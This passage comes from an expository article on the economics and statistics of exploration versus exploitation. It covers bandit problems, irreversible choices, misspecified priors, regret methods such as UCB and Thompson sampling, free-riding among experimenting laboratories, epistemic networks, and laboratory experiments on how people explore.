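| B once, discard it, then A twice | 38% | 0.209 |

Trying A twice and then B gives the same chance of success as trying B and then A twice, because the three trials are the same. But an agent who starts with A pays upkeep on B for up to two periods, while one who starts with B pays upkeep on A for only one. Forand notes that someone who overlooked these costs would think the agent who starts with B was working on the wrong project. In longer problems, she may seem to cling to the weaker project despite repeated failures, when she is giving it a last chance before discarding it.

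### Choices that cannot be undone

Discarding a project and committing to one are both irreversible moves. A hiring committee, for example, stops exploring when it appoints someone. Fershtman and Pavan explain that such problems generally have no index solution. Exceptions include cases where the agent must examine an option a minimum number of times before she can commit to it, after which further examination can only make a still acceptable option look better.

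An experiment can do irreversible harm. Suppose that in the bad-news version of the running example, a breakdown closes the laboratory forever instead of sending the director back to the reliable line. Starting on the doubtful line is then worth 3p, because she gets 3 a year if it is good and nothing if it is bad. She should start only if her belief p is above 1/3, instead of 1/7. This is the myopic cutoff, because she can no longer act on bad news when it arrives. If only half of all breakdowns closed the laboratory, the cutoff would be 1/4.

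The cutoff can also rise above the myopic cutoff. If the accident would also close nine other laboratories, each earning 1 a year, and the director cares about them as much as her own, she should start only if her belief is at least 0.78.

The risk of permanent loss also makes it more valuable to investigate first. Suppose only her own laboratory is at risk, and while the doubtful line is idle she can run a harmless study that would expose a bad line at a rate of 0.2 a year. At a belief of 0.5, she would start the line at once if a breakdown were harmless. With the laboratory at stake, she should study the line for two years first and start it only when her belief reaches 0.6. At that point, waiting gives up 0.8 a year in expected payoff. This equals the expected benefit of waiting, because the study exposes a bad line at an expected rate of 0.08 a year, and doing so saves the reliable line's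 future payoffs, worth 10.

Permanent loss also undermines methods that guarantee learning by trying every option repeatedly. Robbins's player could keep tossing the worse-looking coin because a bad toss cost at most a dollar. If each of those tosses had a 1 percent chance of ending the game, there would be a 63 percent chance of it ending within a hundred of them, and a player who kept making them forever would almost certainly lose everything.

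## When the prior is wrong or cannot be given

Every policy so far has started from a prior. Before working on her doubtful line, the director knew how likely it was to be right, and the best plan depended on that probability. A real director may get the probability wrong or have no good way to choose one.

### Why a pessimistic error can last

Suppose 30 percent of lines like the director's are right, but she puts the chance at 0.1. This is below the cutoff of 1/7, so she never tries the line and gets 1 a year. With the correct prior she would have worked on it for up to 4.7 years, and her expected payoff would have been 1.19. She won't discover the mistake, because working on the reliable line gives her no evidence about the doubtful one. An agent with a correct prior may also settle on the worse project, but the director could have followed a better policy.

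The effect of a wrong prior can persist when the learner's choices determine which data she sees. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) contrasts this with passive learning, where data arrive whatever the learner does and the effect typically fades.

Errors of optimism correct themselves. If only 10 percent of such lines are right and the director starts at 0.5, she still leaves after nine years without news. Each doubling of her starting odds delays this by 3.5 years. On average she would get 0.65 a year when she could have had 1, a larger loss than the pessimist's. But if a hundred laboratories make the same mistake, they expect 42 breakthroughs within nine years and get about eight, so their successors can see that the prior was too high. A hundred pessimistic laboratories produce no successes and no failures, so their successors have no reason to change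 the prior.

### Estimating the prior from past projects

One remedy is to keep the Bayesian model and estimate the prior from the record of similar projects, a method called empirical Bayes. A simple count of past successes gives too low a prior, because researchers give up on some lines that would have succeeded. Suppose that a hundred past laboratories each pursued one line of research, that half of the lines were right, and that each laboratory gave up after nine years without a breakthrough. About 42 would have had a breakthrough, so a simple count would give a prior of 0.42 instead of 0.5.

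Adusumilli, Gu and Tao (2026), in *Empirical Bayes for Compound Adaptive Experiments*, show that maximum likelihood avoids this error. The analyst looks for the prior that makes the record most probable, and calculates as if the length of every project were fixed in advance. This works because a researcher can base her decision to stop on what she has seen, but not on the true quality, which she doesn't know. Her stopping rule therefore multiplies the probability of the record by the same factor whatever the quality, so it doesn't affect which prior the analyst chooses. Their proof is for normally distributed outcomes, but the same reasoning applies to the laboratory example. If the share of right lines is q, a breakthrough within nine years has probability 5q/6, so with 42 successes in a hundred the estimate of q is about one half.

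They also give a way to check a prior, which should equal the average of the beliefs it leads to. With a prior of 0.5, 42 laboratories end with a belief of 1 and the 58 silent ones with a belief of 1/7, for an average of 0.5. With a prior of 0.4, the silent laboratories would end at 0.1 and the average would be 0.475, so 0.4 is too low. They applied their method to 61 experiments by the fashion retailer ASOS without knowing how the company had decided when to stop each one.

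Schultzberg and Frånberg (2026), in *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing*, say that a reliable prior requires about 200 past experiments. Their figure is for online tests, where the analyst must estimate both how often a change has any effect and how large the effects are. The director needs fewer past cases if she only wants to know whether to start. If 30 percent of lines are right and she has records of 20 comparable ones, each pursued until it produced a breakthrough or went nine years without one, her estimate will fall below the cutoff only 9 percent of the time.

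A poorly selected set of past cases does more harm than a small one. Schultzberg and Frånberg find that if an archive keeps only the successes, the estimated share of real effects approaches one. A director who relied on such an archive would never leave a silent line. Pooling unlike cases is also misleading. Suppose an archive mixes equal numbers of cases from a field where 10 percent of ideas are right and a field where 50 percent are, and everyone adopts a prior of 0.3. A director in the poorer field then expects 0.81 instead of 1, and one in the richer field expects 1.57 instead of 1.64. More data of the same kind would not correct either problem.

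Adusumilli and colleagues think it reasonable to pool the ASOS experiments, which one business unit ran, but not to pool experiments on advertising with experiments on drugs. An idea without precedents has no comparable cases to pool, and a field that everyone has avoided has no record at all. The method therefore helps least in these cases, where an overly pessimistic prior is most likely to persist.

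The director could also ask experts. *Reinforcing RCTs with Multiple Priors while Learning about External Validity* (Finan and Pouzo, 2021) treats each past experiment or expert as a separate Bayesian model and weights the models by how probable the evidence makes them. With one project that is either good or bad, this means taking a weighted average of the priors. If one expert puts the probability that the project is good at 0.1 and another puts it at 0.5, the director should start as long as she gives the second expert a weight of at least 11 percent.

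### Guarding against the worst prior

Someone who cannot settle on one prior may keep a set of them, such as every value from 0.1 to 0.5, and judge each plan by the prior under which it does worst. Economists call this kind of uncertainty ambiguity. In the standard model, this caution makes a pessimistic error permanent. The reliable line yields the same whether or not the doubtful idea is right, and time on the doubtful line yields more if it is right, so the worst prior is always the lowest. The agent therefore behaves exactly like a Bayesian with the lowest prior in the set, as Auster, Che and Mierendorff (2022) point out in *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping*. The director never starts the doubtful line if her priors run from 0.1 to 0.5, and she gives up on it after 4.7 years if they run from 0.3 to 0.5.

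Li (2019), in *The K-armed bandit problem with multiple priors*, proves that an index rule still works when an agent has several independent projects and a set of priors for each. A project's index is at most the lowest index given by any single prior in its set. For priors from 0.1 to 0.5, the single-prior indices of the doubtful line run from 0.75 to 2.25, so its index is at most 0.75, below the reliable line's 1. The incentive to try a project therefore falls as that project becomes more ambiguous and rises as the other projects become more ambiguous. In an earlier dissertation, *Models of Information Acquisition under Ambiguity*, Li contrasts this with ordinary risk, which typically makes experimenting more attractive.

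The ambiguity can also be about the noise in a project's payoffs instead of the prior. In *Robust Experimentation in the Continuous Time Bandit Problem*, Pourbabaee (2021) finds that the cutoff belief rises with the agent's aversion to this ambiguity, so she again gives up sooner. The cutoff rises further if she also has an unambiguous source of information about the project, as it did when the director could study a line without using it.

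Ambiguity can lengthen exploration when giving up could also be a mistake. In the main model of Auster and colleagues, a person pays for each year of research and then makes an irreversible choice, which may be wrong either way. In one of their examples, a biotech executive is trying to establish that a drug works. At first, her worst case is that it doesn't work and the research is a waste of money. After a long time without news, when she is about to give up, her worst case is that the drug does work. She then acts on her most optimistic belief and continues until it falls to the cutoff. With priors from 0.3 to 0.5 and an arrival rate of 0.2 per year, she would stop 4.2 years later than a Bayesian with a prior of 0.3.

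She can foresee this at the start, and may prefer to stop early rather than begin a search that she will not end in time. If her set of priors is wide enough, she goes through a period in which she may stop at a random moment, typically well before a Bayesian would. *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency* (2017) models an agent who never changes her mind in this way. It finds that greater ambiguity lengthens sampling up to a point, beyond which no learning is worthwhile.

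### Regret and the Lai–Robbins bound

Other methods take the opposite approach and are optimistic about what is unknown about a project. *Gittins' theorem under uncertainty* (2019) grew out of the apparent contradiction between the pessimism of cautious decision makers and the optimism of successful bandit methods. The optimistic methods usually don't use a prior. They aim to keep regret low whatever the truth is. Regret is the expected shortfall compared with always using the best project, usually without discounting.

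In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved a limit on how low regret can be. They considered methods whose regret grows more slowly than any power of the number of rounds, on every problem in a given class. Over a large number of rounds T, such a method must use each inferior project at least about

ln T ÷ D

times on average. Here D measures how much evidence one use provides, on average, that the project is not in fact the best. For two coins that land heads 50 and 40 percent of the time, D is 0.020. In a million tosses, the player must toss the worse coin about 690 times and lose about 69 heads.

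The laboratory example shows where the logarithm comes from. A right line produces no news for x years with probability exp(−0.2x), and abandoning it loses 2 a year for the rest of the horizon. To keep this expected loss from growing with the horizon T, the director must keep trying the line until that probability falls to about 1/T, which takes ln T ÷ 0.2 years. That is 23 years for a horizon of a century and another 3.5 years each time the horizon doubles, so with an unlimited horizon she can never abandon the line for good.

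### Upper confidence bounds

The method of upper confidence bounds chooses the project that would be best if each were as good as the evidence plausibly allows. Gur and Momeni (2020), in *Adaptive Sequential Experiments with Unknown Information Arrival Processes*, describe a common version, UCB1:

1. Use every project once.
2. For each project, compute its average payoff so far and add a bonus of √(cσ² × ln t ÷ n), where t is the current round, n is the number of times the agent has used the project, σ measures the noise in payoffs and c is a constant greater than 2.
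3. Use the project with the highest total, record the payoff and return to step 2.

For payoffs between 0 and 1, σ is at most one half, and with c = 4 the bonus is √(ln t ÷ n). Suppose that after a hundred rounds, project A has averaged 0.6 over 80 uses and project B 0.4 over 20. Adding the bonus gives 0.84 for A and 0.88 for B, so the agent uses B. If B keeps averaging 0.4, its bonus shrinks and she returns to A after four more uses. While she stays with A, ln t keeps growing and so does B's bonus, so she will eventually try B again. A run of bad luck therefore can't rule out a project permanently, whereas a pessimistic prior can.

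*A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* (2019) shows that with discounting and normally distributed payoffs, the Gittins index approaches a Bayesian upper confidence bound as the agent becomes more patient.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson's 1933 proposal for dividing patients between treatments is now a standard method. It uses a prior, but less rigidly than the best Bayesian policy does:

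1. Start with a probability distribution over how good each project is.
2. Draw one possible value for each project at random from the current distributions.
3. Use the project with the highest draw.
4. Update the distribution with the result and return to step 2.

The agent therefore uses each project with the probability that it is the best, given what she knows. In the running example, the director would spend half her time on the doubtful line at first, and less as time without news lowered her belief in it. She would never drop it completely, so she would eventually discover every right idea, half of them within 8.5 years and nine tenths within 57.

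The table compares this with the best policy for her prior, when the prior may be wrong.

| Prior | True share of right ideas | Best policy for that prior | Thompson sampling | Best policy for the true share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.64 | 1.48 | 1.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.19 |

Thompson sampling does better in both rows where the prior is wrong, because the director divides her time instead of committing to one line. With a correct prior of 0.5, it does worse than even staying on the doubtful line forever, which is worth 1.5.

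Thompson sampling's performance still depends on the prior. In *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, Liu and Li (2015) study a choice between a known option and one that is either slightly better or slightly worse. If the prior gave the truth a small probability p, regret over T rounds can grow in proportion to √(T/p). Reducing p from 0.5 to 0.005 therefore makes the worst-case regret ten times as large.

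*Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (2021) gives a more general bound on the payoff lost by using a wrong prior. Over H rounds, the loss is at most 2H² × (distance between the wrong and correct priors) × (range of average payoffs). The loss can never exceed H times the range, so for ten rounds the bound is informative only if the distance between the priors is less than 0.05.

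### What regret methods give up

The Lai–Robbins bound gives a loss fifty years from now the same weight as a loss today. Over a horizon of a century, it requires spending 23 years on a wrong idea, whereas a director who discounts at a rate of 0.1 leaves the idea after nine years.

The guarantees also describe long runs. If A keeps averaging 0.6 and B 0.4, the version of UCB1 above chooses B in about seven of the first twenty rounds. Someone who makes a choice only twenty times in her life gets little benefit from that exploration.

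UCB1 is particularly ill-suited to rare, decisive news, because its bonus depends on the possible size of payoffs and not on how news arrives. Suppose the director chooses a line every month, a breakthrough pays its 15 immediately, and her idea is wrong. With payoffs between 0 and 15, the bonus is 15 × √(ln t ÷ n), which takes about 35,000 years to fall below the reliable line's 1/12 a month. Versions that use the exact form of the payoff distribution can come close to the Lai–Robbins bound, but the director must then know that form.

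Thompson sampling needs a prior when it uses the exact model, as it does in the table. Liu and Li also assume, in deriving their upper bounds on regret, that no single observation can change the odds by more than a fixed factor, which excludes conclusive news.

### Extra information from an unknown process

Gur and Momeni show that these methods do have an advantage when information also arrives from sources other than the learner's own choices. Their example is an online shop that must decide whether to recommend an established brand of headphones or a new one. Some customers reach the new brand's page from a search engine, and their purchases are evidence about the brand even if the shop never recommends it. The shop doesn't know how many such customers will come, or when.

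Gur and Momeni derive the lowest worst-case regret that any method can achieve for each possible pattern of information arrivals. Without extra information, this regret grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. If information arrives steadily, it stays below a fixed limit no matter how many rounds there are. The same amount of information helps more if it comes early, when the shop knows little and has many decisions ahead.

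UCB1 and Thompson sampling achieve this lowest regret, up to a constant factor, without knowing the pattern. The shop only has to include the extra observations in its averages and counts. The count n then grows without any recommendations, the bonus shrinks, and the shop explores less. Methods with a fixed schedule don't adapt. Forced sampling tries each option at preset times, and a common rule called ε-greedy picks an option at random with a preset, declining probability. Both keep exploring after outside evidence has settled the question. Gur and Momeni adjust ε-greedy by moving its clock forward whenever extra data arrive.

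This result is narrower than a solution to the bandit problem with an unknown news process. The shop sees a payoff every round and does not discount, and the extra data are many noisy readings instead of one decisive event. The shop must also know how to convert these readings into estimates of what a recommendation would earn. Gur and Momeni find that if it gets the conversion wrong, it may do worse than with no extra data.

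### When to stop sampling

*How to Sample and When to Stop Sampling* (Adusumilli, 2025) applies regret to an experiment that ends in one lasting choice between two treatments. The aim is to minimize the worst possible regret, including the cost of each observation. Adusumilli sets aside maximizing the worst possible payoff because it would mean never experimenting and always keeping the status quo.

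Under the best rule, the experimenter divides observations between the treatments in proportion to how variable their outcomes are, and keeps this division whatever the results. She stops when the difference between the average outcomes, multiplied by the number of observations, passes a threshold, and adopts the treatment with the better average. Suppose both treatments have a standard deviation of 1, and an observation costs a thousandth of the value of raising the average outcome by 1. The threshold is then about 10.7, so she needs a difference of 0.43 to stop after 25 observations and 0.11 after 100.

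Under the prior that is worst for this rule, she needs 40 percent fewer observations on average than a fixed-length experiment with the same regret from wrong choices. She still picks the worse treatment about 23 percent of the time, because the rule weighs the loss from a mistake against the cost of more data instead of holding the error rate to a preset level.

Adusumilli's rule is also the best Bayesian policy for that worst prior, under which one treatment is better than the other by a fixed amount. An experimenter with this prior attributes a long near-tie to noise and continues. Someone with a bell-shaped prior would conclude that the treatments hardly differ and stop.

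The same criterion can include discounting, and it gives the director in the running example a plan without requiring a prior. If she leaves after T silent years, her regret is 2 × exp(−0.3T) a year if the idea is right and 1 − exp(−0.1T) if it is wrong. The larger of the two is smallest at 5.3 years, when both are 0.41. A Bayesian with a prior of 0.32 would leave at the same time. If 30 percent of such ideas are right, this plan is worth 1.19, almost exactly the maximum. If half are right, it is worth 1.59, compared with a maximum of 1.64. If only 10 percent are right, it is worth 0.79, and she would have done better never to start.

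## When several people explore and learn from one another

So far the director has worked alone. If other laboratories were testing the same idea and she could see their results, she could learn from them without giving up anything herself, and they could learn from hers. Cripps and colleagues give the examples of health authorities trying the same new drug in different regions and oil companies exploring the same new site.

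Suppose five laboratories each have a reliable line worth 1 a year and their own copy of the doubtful line. The idea behind the doubtful line is either right for all five or wrong for all five, whereas Klein and Rady's drug companies have opposed hypotheses. If the idea is right, each laboratory that works on it produces breakthroughs at a rate of 0.2 a year, independently of the others. All five see one another's work and results, so they always hold the same belief. After the first breakthrough at any of them, all five switch to the doubtful line for good.

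### What a team would do

Another moment on the doubtful line still costs a laboratory 1 − 3p a year, but the news it may bring, at an expected rate of 0.2p, is now worth 20 to each of the five, or 100 in total. A team that maximizes its members' average payoff should therefore continue until 1 − 3p = 20p, which happens at a belief of 1/23, or 0.043. A laboratory that counts only its own gain stops at 1/7, as before. For a team of N, the general formula is

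team cutoff = rs / ((r + NL)(g − s) + rs)

If an idea starts with even odds of being right, the team of five laboratories gives up after 3.1 years, or 15.5 years of combined work. It abandons 4.5 percent of right ideas, compared with 16.7 percent for a lone laboratory, and each member's expected payoff is 1.83 a year instead of 1.64.

### Why each would rather wait

Five directors who each care only about their own laboratory will not behave like this. Suppose the belief is 0.2 and four of them intend to work full time until it reaches 1/7, which will take six months. If the fifth director were alone, her work would bring her information worth 0.44 a year at a cost of 0.40, so she would do it. With the other four at work, the same effort is worth only 0.03 a year to her, because she will soon learn nearly as much from theirs. She should therefore stay on the reliable line and wait, which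 economists call free-riding.

Every director can reason this way, so we look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which nobody can gain by departing alone. Cripps and colleagues consider equilibria in which each player's effort depends only on the current belief, and find exactly one in which all players use the same strategy. In the example, all five laboratories work full time on the doubtful line for nine months, until their belief falls to 0.31. Each then gives the line a shrinking share of its time. At a belief of 0.2, that share is 2.4 percent, so the five together put in about an eighth of one laboratory's full-time effort. Without news, they take 8.0 years to reach that belief, while a lone explorer would take 6.9.

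Their belief then slowly approaches 1/7 but never reaches it. In the long run they do as much research in total as a single laboratory would, and they miss the same share of right ideas, one in six. Each still does better than it would alone, with an expected payoff of 1.71 a year, because they share the cost of the research and do the early part of it quickly.

Laboratories can do better by taking turns. If no news comes, in the most unequal arrangement for two laboratories, both work on the doubtful line for 2.4 years, then the second works on it alone for seven months, and then the first works on it alone for 3.7 years, until the belief reaches 1/7.

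The swap is necessary. While one laboratory rests and the other works, the resting laboratory's gain over the reliable payoff equals the value to it of one laboratory's research. If that gain is larger than the cost of doing research itself, it should join in. If a laboratory expected to rest until the belief fell to 1/7, its gain would exceed that cost at a belief of 0.26, so it would not rest there. This is why Cripps and colleagues find no equilibrium in which every player works above some cutoff and rests below it. Das, Klein and Schmid (2024), in *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric safe options*, show that such an equilibrium does exist for two players whose safe payoffs differ enough. The player with the better safe project explores less, which may help explain why new technologies often come from startups.

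If the laboratories take a finite number of turns, research ends at 1/7 however they arrange them. The laboratory with the last turn has no one left to rely on and counts only its own gain, so it stops where a lone laboratory would. Cripps and colleagues show that laboratories could get close to the team's total amount of research by taking infinitely many, ever shorter turns, so that no one is ever last. Hörner, Klein and Rady (2019), in *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games*, point out that this arrangement has no counterpart when laboratories can change course only at fixed intervals.

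### The encouragement effect

The presence of others can also make people explore more. In the bad-news version of the example, a lone laboratory would not start on the doubtful line at a belief of 0.14, just below its cutoff. But if four other laboratories would start as soon as the belief passed 1/7, six weeks of work without a breakdown would bring them in, and they would then help find out whether the line is good. This gives the first laboratory a reason to start that it would not have alone. Bolton and Harris first described this effect in their model of fluctuating payoffs and called it the encouragement effect.

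Cripps and colleagues explain that the effect occurs only if exploring now makes others more likely to explore later, and their later exploration is useful to the one who went first. When good news is conclusive, these two conditions never hold together, so nothing offsets free-riding. Until a breakthrough arrives, belief in the idea only falls, so nobody else starts exploring. After a breakthrough everyone explores, but the laboratory that had it already knows the idea is right and learns nothing more from the others.

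The encouragement effect returns when good news is not conclusive. In the earlier version where a wrong idea occasionally produces results by luck, one result raises the belief that the idea is right from 0.11 to 0.55. The other laboratories return to the idea, and because nobody is sure yet, the laboratory that got the first result can still learn from theirs. Keller and Rady prove that, in their model with lucky results, the effect is present in every equilibrium where strategies depend only on the current belief.

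### Strategies with a memory

That last condition rules out threats, because if effort depends only on the belief, nobody can respond to a laboratory that has stopped doing its share. Hörner and colleagues drop the condition and let laboratories change course at short, fixed intervals. The strongest threat is then that if one shirks, all the others will abandon the idea for good.

Whether the threat works depends on the form of the news. In Bolton and Harris's model, payoffs fluctuate continuously, so a short spell of work moves the belief slightly up or down. After a slight rise, the others are still willing to carry out the threat, so a laboratory that shirks loses the prospect of further joint research. Hörner and colleagues prove that whenever payoffs have an informative component of this kind, called a diffusion component, players can get arbitrarily close to the team's policy as the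 intervals shrink. Hörner and Skrzypacz report that full efficiency is also possible when the news is bad.

With conclusive good news, the threat has no effect near the cutoff, because everyone will use the doubtful line after a breakthrough, whatever anyone did before, and everyone is about to stop if no breakthrough comes. Research therefore still ends at the cutoff of 1/7, although threats can keep all five laboratories at full effort until then. The table compares the outcomes for the running example.

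| | Belief at which research ends | Silent years until then | Chance of abandoning a right idea | Expected payoff of each laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One laboratory alone | 0.143 | 9.0 | 16.7% | 1.64 |
| Five, effort depends only on belief, all alike | 0.143 | never quite reached | 16.7% | 1.71 |
| Five, best equilibrium with threats | 0.143 | 1.8 | 16.7% | 1.78 |
| Five as a team | 0.043 | 3.1 | 4.5% | 1.83 |

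Slow research accounts for more than half of these laboratories' loss from free-riding, and stopping too early accounts for the rest. In the version with lucky results, a lone laboratory stops at 0.120 and a team of five at 0.042. The best equilibrium stops in between, at 0.087, by the formula of Hörner and colleagues.

### When the players cannot see everything

The amount of effort also depends on what the laboratories can observe. Hörner and Skrzypacz describe a model by Alessandro Bonatti and Hörner in which collaborators see one another's successes but not one another's effort, and a single breakthrough benefits all of them. In the good-news case, they work harder than they would if effort were visible. When colleagues can see someone slacking, they attribute part of the lack of success to her idleness, so they stay more optimistic about the project and work harder later, which rewards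 her for slacking. In the bad-news case, visible slacking leaves colleagues less optimistic than if she had worked, so they work less and she is worse off.

The opposite case, in which players see one another's choices but not the results, is harder to solve. Renault and colleagues made progress on it in December 2025 with a model of two players who choose in turn. A laboratory that has had a breakthrough never leaves the doubtful line of research, so when one laboratory stays, the other must allow for the possibility that it has succeeded. A laboratory without a success can take advantage of this by staying a little longer. Staying hides its failures and keeps the other laboratory hopeful enough to run another trial. The first laboratory can later infer the result of that trial from whether the other stays or leaves, so it learns from two trials while running only one itself.

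Suppose two laboratories in the running example each choose once a year. A last trial is worth running for its own sake down to a belief of 0.155, or down to 0.111 if it will also induce the other laboratory to run one. When results are public, the two would run nine trials in total before giving up, the same number as one laboratory alone, while a team of two would run 12. Renault and colleagues prove that when results are private, the total is at least nine in every equilibrium. Their argument implies a total between 11 and 22 in any equilibrium where neither laboratory randomizes and each takes the other's departure as a sign of failure, though for some priors no such equilibrium exists.

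Each laboratory knows that the other may be bluffing, so it discounts what it sees. If the idea is wrong, a laboratory's own failures eventually outweigh any hope it takes from the other's persistence, so the two cannot encourage each other forever, but they may go on for too long. Secrecy corrects the shortage of exploration that free-riding causes, but it can lead to too much exploration. Renault and colleagues find that, in general, two players can run up to about twice as many trials as a team would.

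### Networks of explorers

Most people see some colleagues' results but not others'. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2024), in *Experimentation in Networks*, place forward-looking Bayesian players on a network where each sees only her neighbors' successes, not their effort. As in the standard model, a single success proves that the risky option is good. Each player explores until some date and then stops unless she has seen a success. The more she expects to learn from her neighbors, the earlier she stops.

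If everyone is connected to everyone else, the whole group explores only as much as one person would, however large it is. If the players stand in a long line and see only their neighbors, total exploration grows without limit as the line gets longer, and everyone eventually learns the truth. But news of a success passes along the line one person at a time, so many people wait a long time for it. In large random networks, Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn find that total information falls steadily as connections become denser, while the players' welfare is highest at an intermediate density, where people still have reason to explore and discoveries spread quickly.

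Philosophers of science had already found that a community may learn more if its members know less about one another's work, but for a different reason. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman gives an example with four medical researchers, who think a new treatment is better than the old one with probabilities 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each uses the treatment she thinks is better, so only the last two try the new one. The new treatment is better, but both get mildly discouraging results, each 1.5 times as likely if it is worse than if it is better. After all four see these results, their probabilities fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. They all use the old treatment from then on, which reveals nothing about the new one, so they never learn that the new one is better. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her probability would have been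 0.56 and she would have tried the new treatment again.

Zollman tested the idea in computer simulations based on a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Researchers in a ring, who each saw the results of two neighbors, settled on the better treatment more often than researchers who saw everyone's results, but took longer. Zollman also simulated every possible network of three to six researchers. In general, sparser networks were more reliable but slower. In a sparse network, a run of unlucky results misleads only a few people, and the rest keep producing evidence that may correct the mistake.

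Zollman's researchers give up too early because they always choose what looks best now and ignore the value of learning. This isn't free-riding, since they never hold back in the hope that someone else will do the work.

Five laboratories that behaved like this in the running example would leave the doubtful line at the myopic cutoff of one third. If they shared every result immediately, they would reach that cutoff after eight months and abandon half of all right ideas. If each saw only its own results, it would work for 3.5 years before leaving, and only one right idea in 32 would produce no breakthrough at any of the five. If they then pooled their results, each could expect 1.83 a year, compared with 1.50 if they shared everything from the start.

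A well-run team that shares everything also gets 1.83. By Good's theorem, free information cannot hurt a team that makes good use of it. Withholding information from researchers helps in this example because it makes them persist, and they could get the same benefit by agreeing to persist.

### How general the effect is

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeats Zollman's simulations with a wider range of parameter values. Zollman had given the old treatment a success rate of 0.5 and the better one 0.501. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage over the fully connected network shrank to less than two percentage points when the better rate was 0.51, and disappeared at 0.525. The advantage was also smaller in larger groups. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, the ring always found the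 better treatment and the fully connected network found it 99.1 percent of the time, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected network.

The advantage was larger when researchers ran fewer trials between exchanges of results, and the short-sighted laboratories show why. If they share all their results but can switch ideas only once a year, five laboratories abandon 37 percent of right ideas, because together they must gather at least five laboratory-years of evidence before any of them can switch. Twenty laboratories would abandon only 2 percent.

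Rosenstock and colleagues never found the effect reversed in Zollman's own model. They conclude that less communication helps only when the problem is hard, with few researchers, little data and theories of nearly equal merit. They also doubt that anyone knows which real communities are in this position. It seems odd to respond to scarce data by ignoring some of it, and they suggest asking for more evidence before the community accepts or rejects a theory, or having some researchers who are stubborn or inclined to explore. In a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, researchers sometimes try the option that looks worse. If they do this often enough, the fully connected network does better than the ring. However, Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, note that whatever keeps a community's options open can also delay its agreement on a theory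 that works.

### Good methods for one and for many

The usefulness of stubborn researchers raises the question of whether a good method for one person is also good for a group. In *The Independence Thesis*, Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks (2011) study this with a model in which scientists on a network face the same bandit problem. A method is a rule for making a scientist's next choice based on what she and her neighbors have observed. They define four standards of good inquiry and prove that individuals can meet a standard while their group fails it, and the reverse. They stress that some versions of the independence thesis are true and others false, depending on the standard.

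The running example has cases of both kinds. The best policy for a lone laboratory is to stop at 1/7, but if all five follow it, they miss almost four times as many right ideas as a team would. Suppose instead that one laboratory works on the doubtful line forever and the other four don't work on it until they see a breakthrough. For a lone laboratory, the first method is worth 1.50 and the second is worth 1, while the best policy is worth 1.64. Together, the five never miss a right idea, and the four cautious laboratories expect 1.67 each.

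Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, accept the thesis in theory but are skeptical of analyses that find real groups succeeding because their members are irrational. One of their examples is the information cascade, in which people who choose in turn copy their predecessors instead of relying on their own evidence. Rich and Liu argue that it is more fruitful to treat this as cooperation. The stubborn laboratory may also be better understood this way. Its director expects 0.14 a year less than she could get by working alone, but she is not making a mistake if she accepts this so that the other four can learn from her.

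## How people explore in experiments and in the field

A director who keeps working on a line of research that has produced no news may be helping her colleagues, or she may be bad at judging when to stop. To find out how people decide, economists have run computer experiments in which participants choose between a safe option and a risky one. They have also fitted bandit models to records from doctors and research laboratories.

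It is hard to tell from someone's choices whether she is following the best policy. In the running example, a director who always waits nine years, without thinking about probabilities, would act just as the best policy requires. Her choices would differ from it only if the circumstances changed. With a prior of 0.3 she should leave after 4.7 years, and with a prior of 0.7 after 13.2. An experimenter therefore has to vary the prior or the payoffs and see whether people adjust.

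### The standard model in a laboratory

Hudja and Woods (2024), in *Exploration versus exploitation*, ran this test on the standard model with good news, varying the prior, the safe payoff and the discount factor. Since subjects can't wait for years, the experiment used a random end instead of discounting. When a task has the same chance of ending at every moment, later payoffs are less likely to arrive, which reduces their expected value just as constant discounting would.

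As predicted, subjects explored longer when the prior was higher, the safe option paid less, and the future mattered more. But they reacted too little to the prior and the safe payoff, and they typically stopped exploring too early.

*A Short Survey on Bandit Experiments* (Hudja and Woods, 2024) reports that a 1997 experiment by Banks, Olson and Porter found no effect of either the discount rate or the value of information, but that its design made it hard to see when a subject was ready to give up. In the newer experiment, subjects could change their choice at almost any moment, so it was easier to measure when they gave up.

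*Bandits in the lab* (Hoelzemann and Klein, 2021) gives detailed figures for a similar task. The study was mainly about groups, but half of its 100 subjects were in a control treatment where each person's risky option was good or bad independently of everyone else's, so each faced the standard model alone. The safe option paid 10 units a second. A good risky option paid 2,500 units at random moments, once every 100 seconds of use on average, and a bad one paid nothing. The risky option was good with prior probability 0.5, and a game lasted two minutes on average. The best policy was to use the risky option for 119 seconds and then give up if it had paid nothing, by which time the probability that it was good had fallen to 0.23.

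Until they had a success or the game ended, these subjects used the risky option 82 percent of the time in pairs and 84 percent in threes. Under the best policy, they would have used it 82 and 85 percent of the time in the same games. The averages were close, but subjects often used the option at the wrong times. At beliefs just above the cutoff, they should have used it all the time but did so only 78 percent of the time. Below the cutoff, they should never have used it but did so between 66 and 76 percent of the time.

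Some of this persistence is a selection effect. A subject's belief fell only while she used the risky option, so people who gave up early never reached low beliefs. Even so, some subjects clearly stopped too soon and others too late. About four fifths of the time, subjects followed some cutoff, never returning to the risky option after leaving it.

The subjects had little to lose by being imprecise. By the theory's formulas, a subject who gave up after one minute instead of two would have lowered her expected earnings from 16.21 to 15.64 Australian dollars. In the running example, a director who waits nine years regardless of the prior loses only 4 percent of her value at a prior of 0.3 and 1 percent at 0.7. Low stakes can explain why people do not adjust much, but not why Hudja and Woods's subjects mostly erred in the same direction.

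### Why people give up too early

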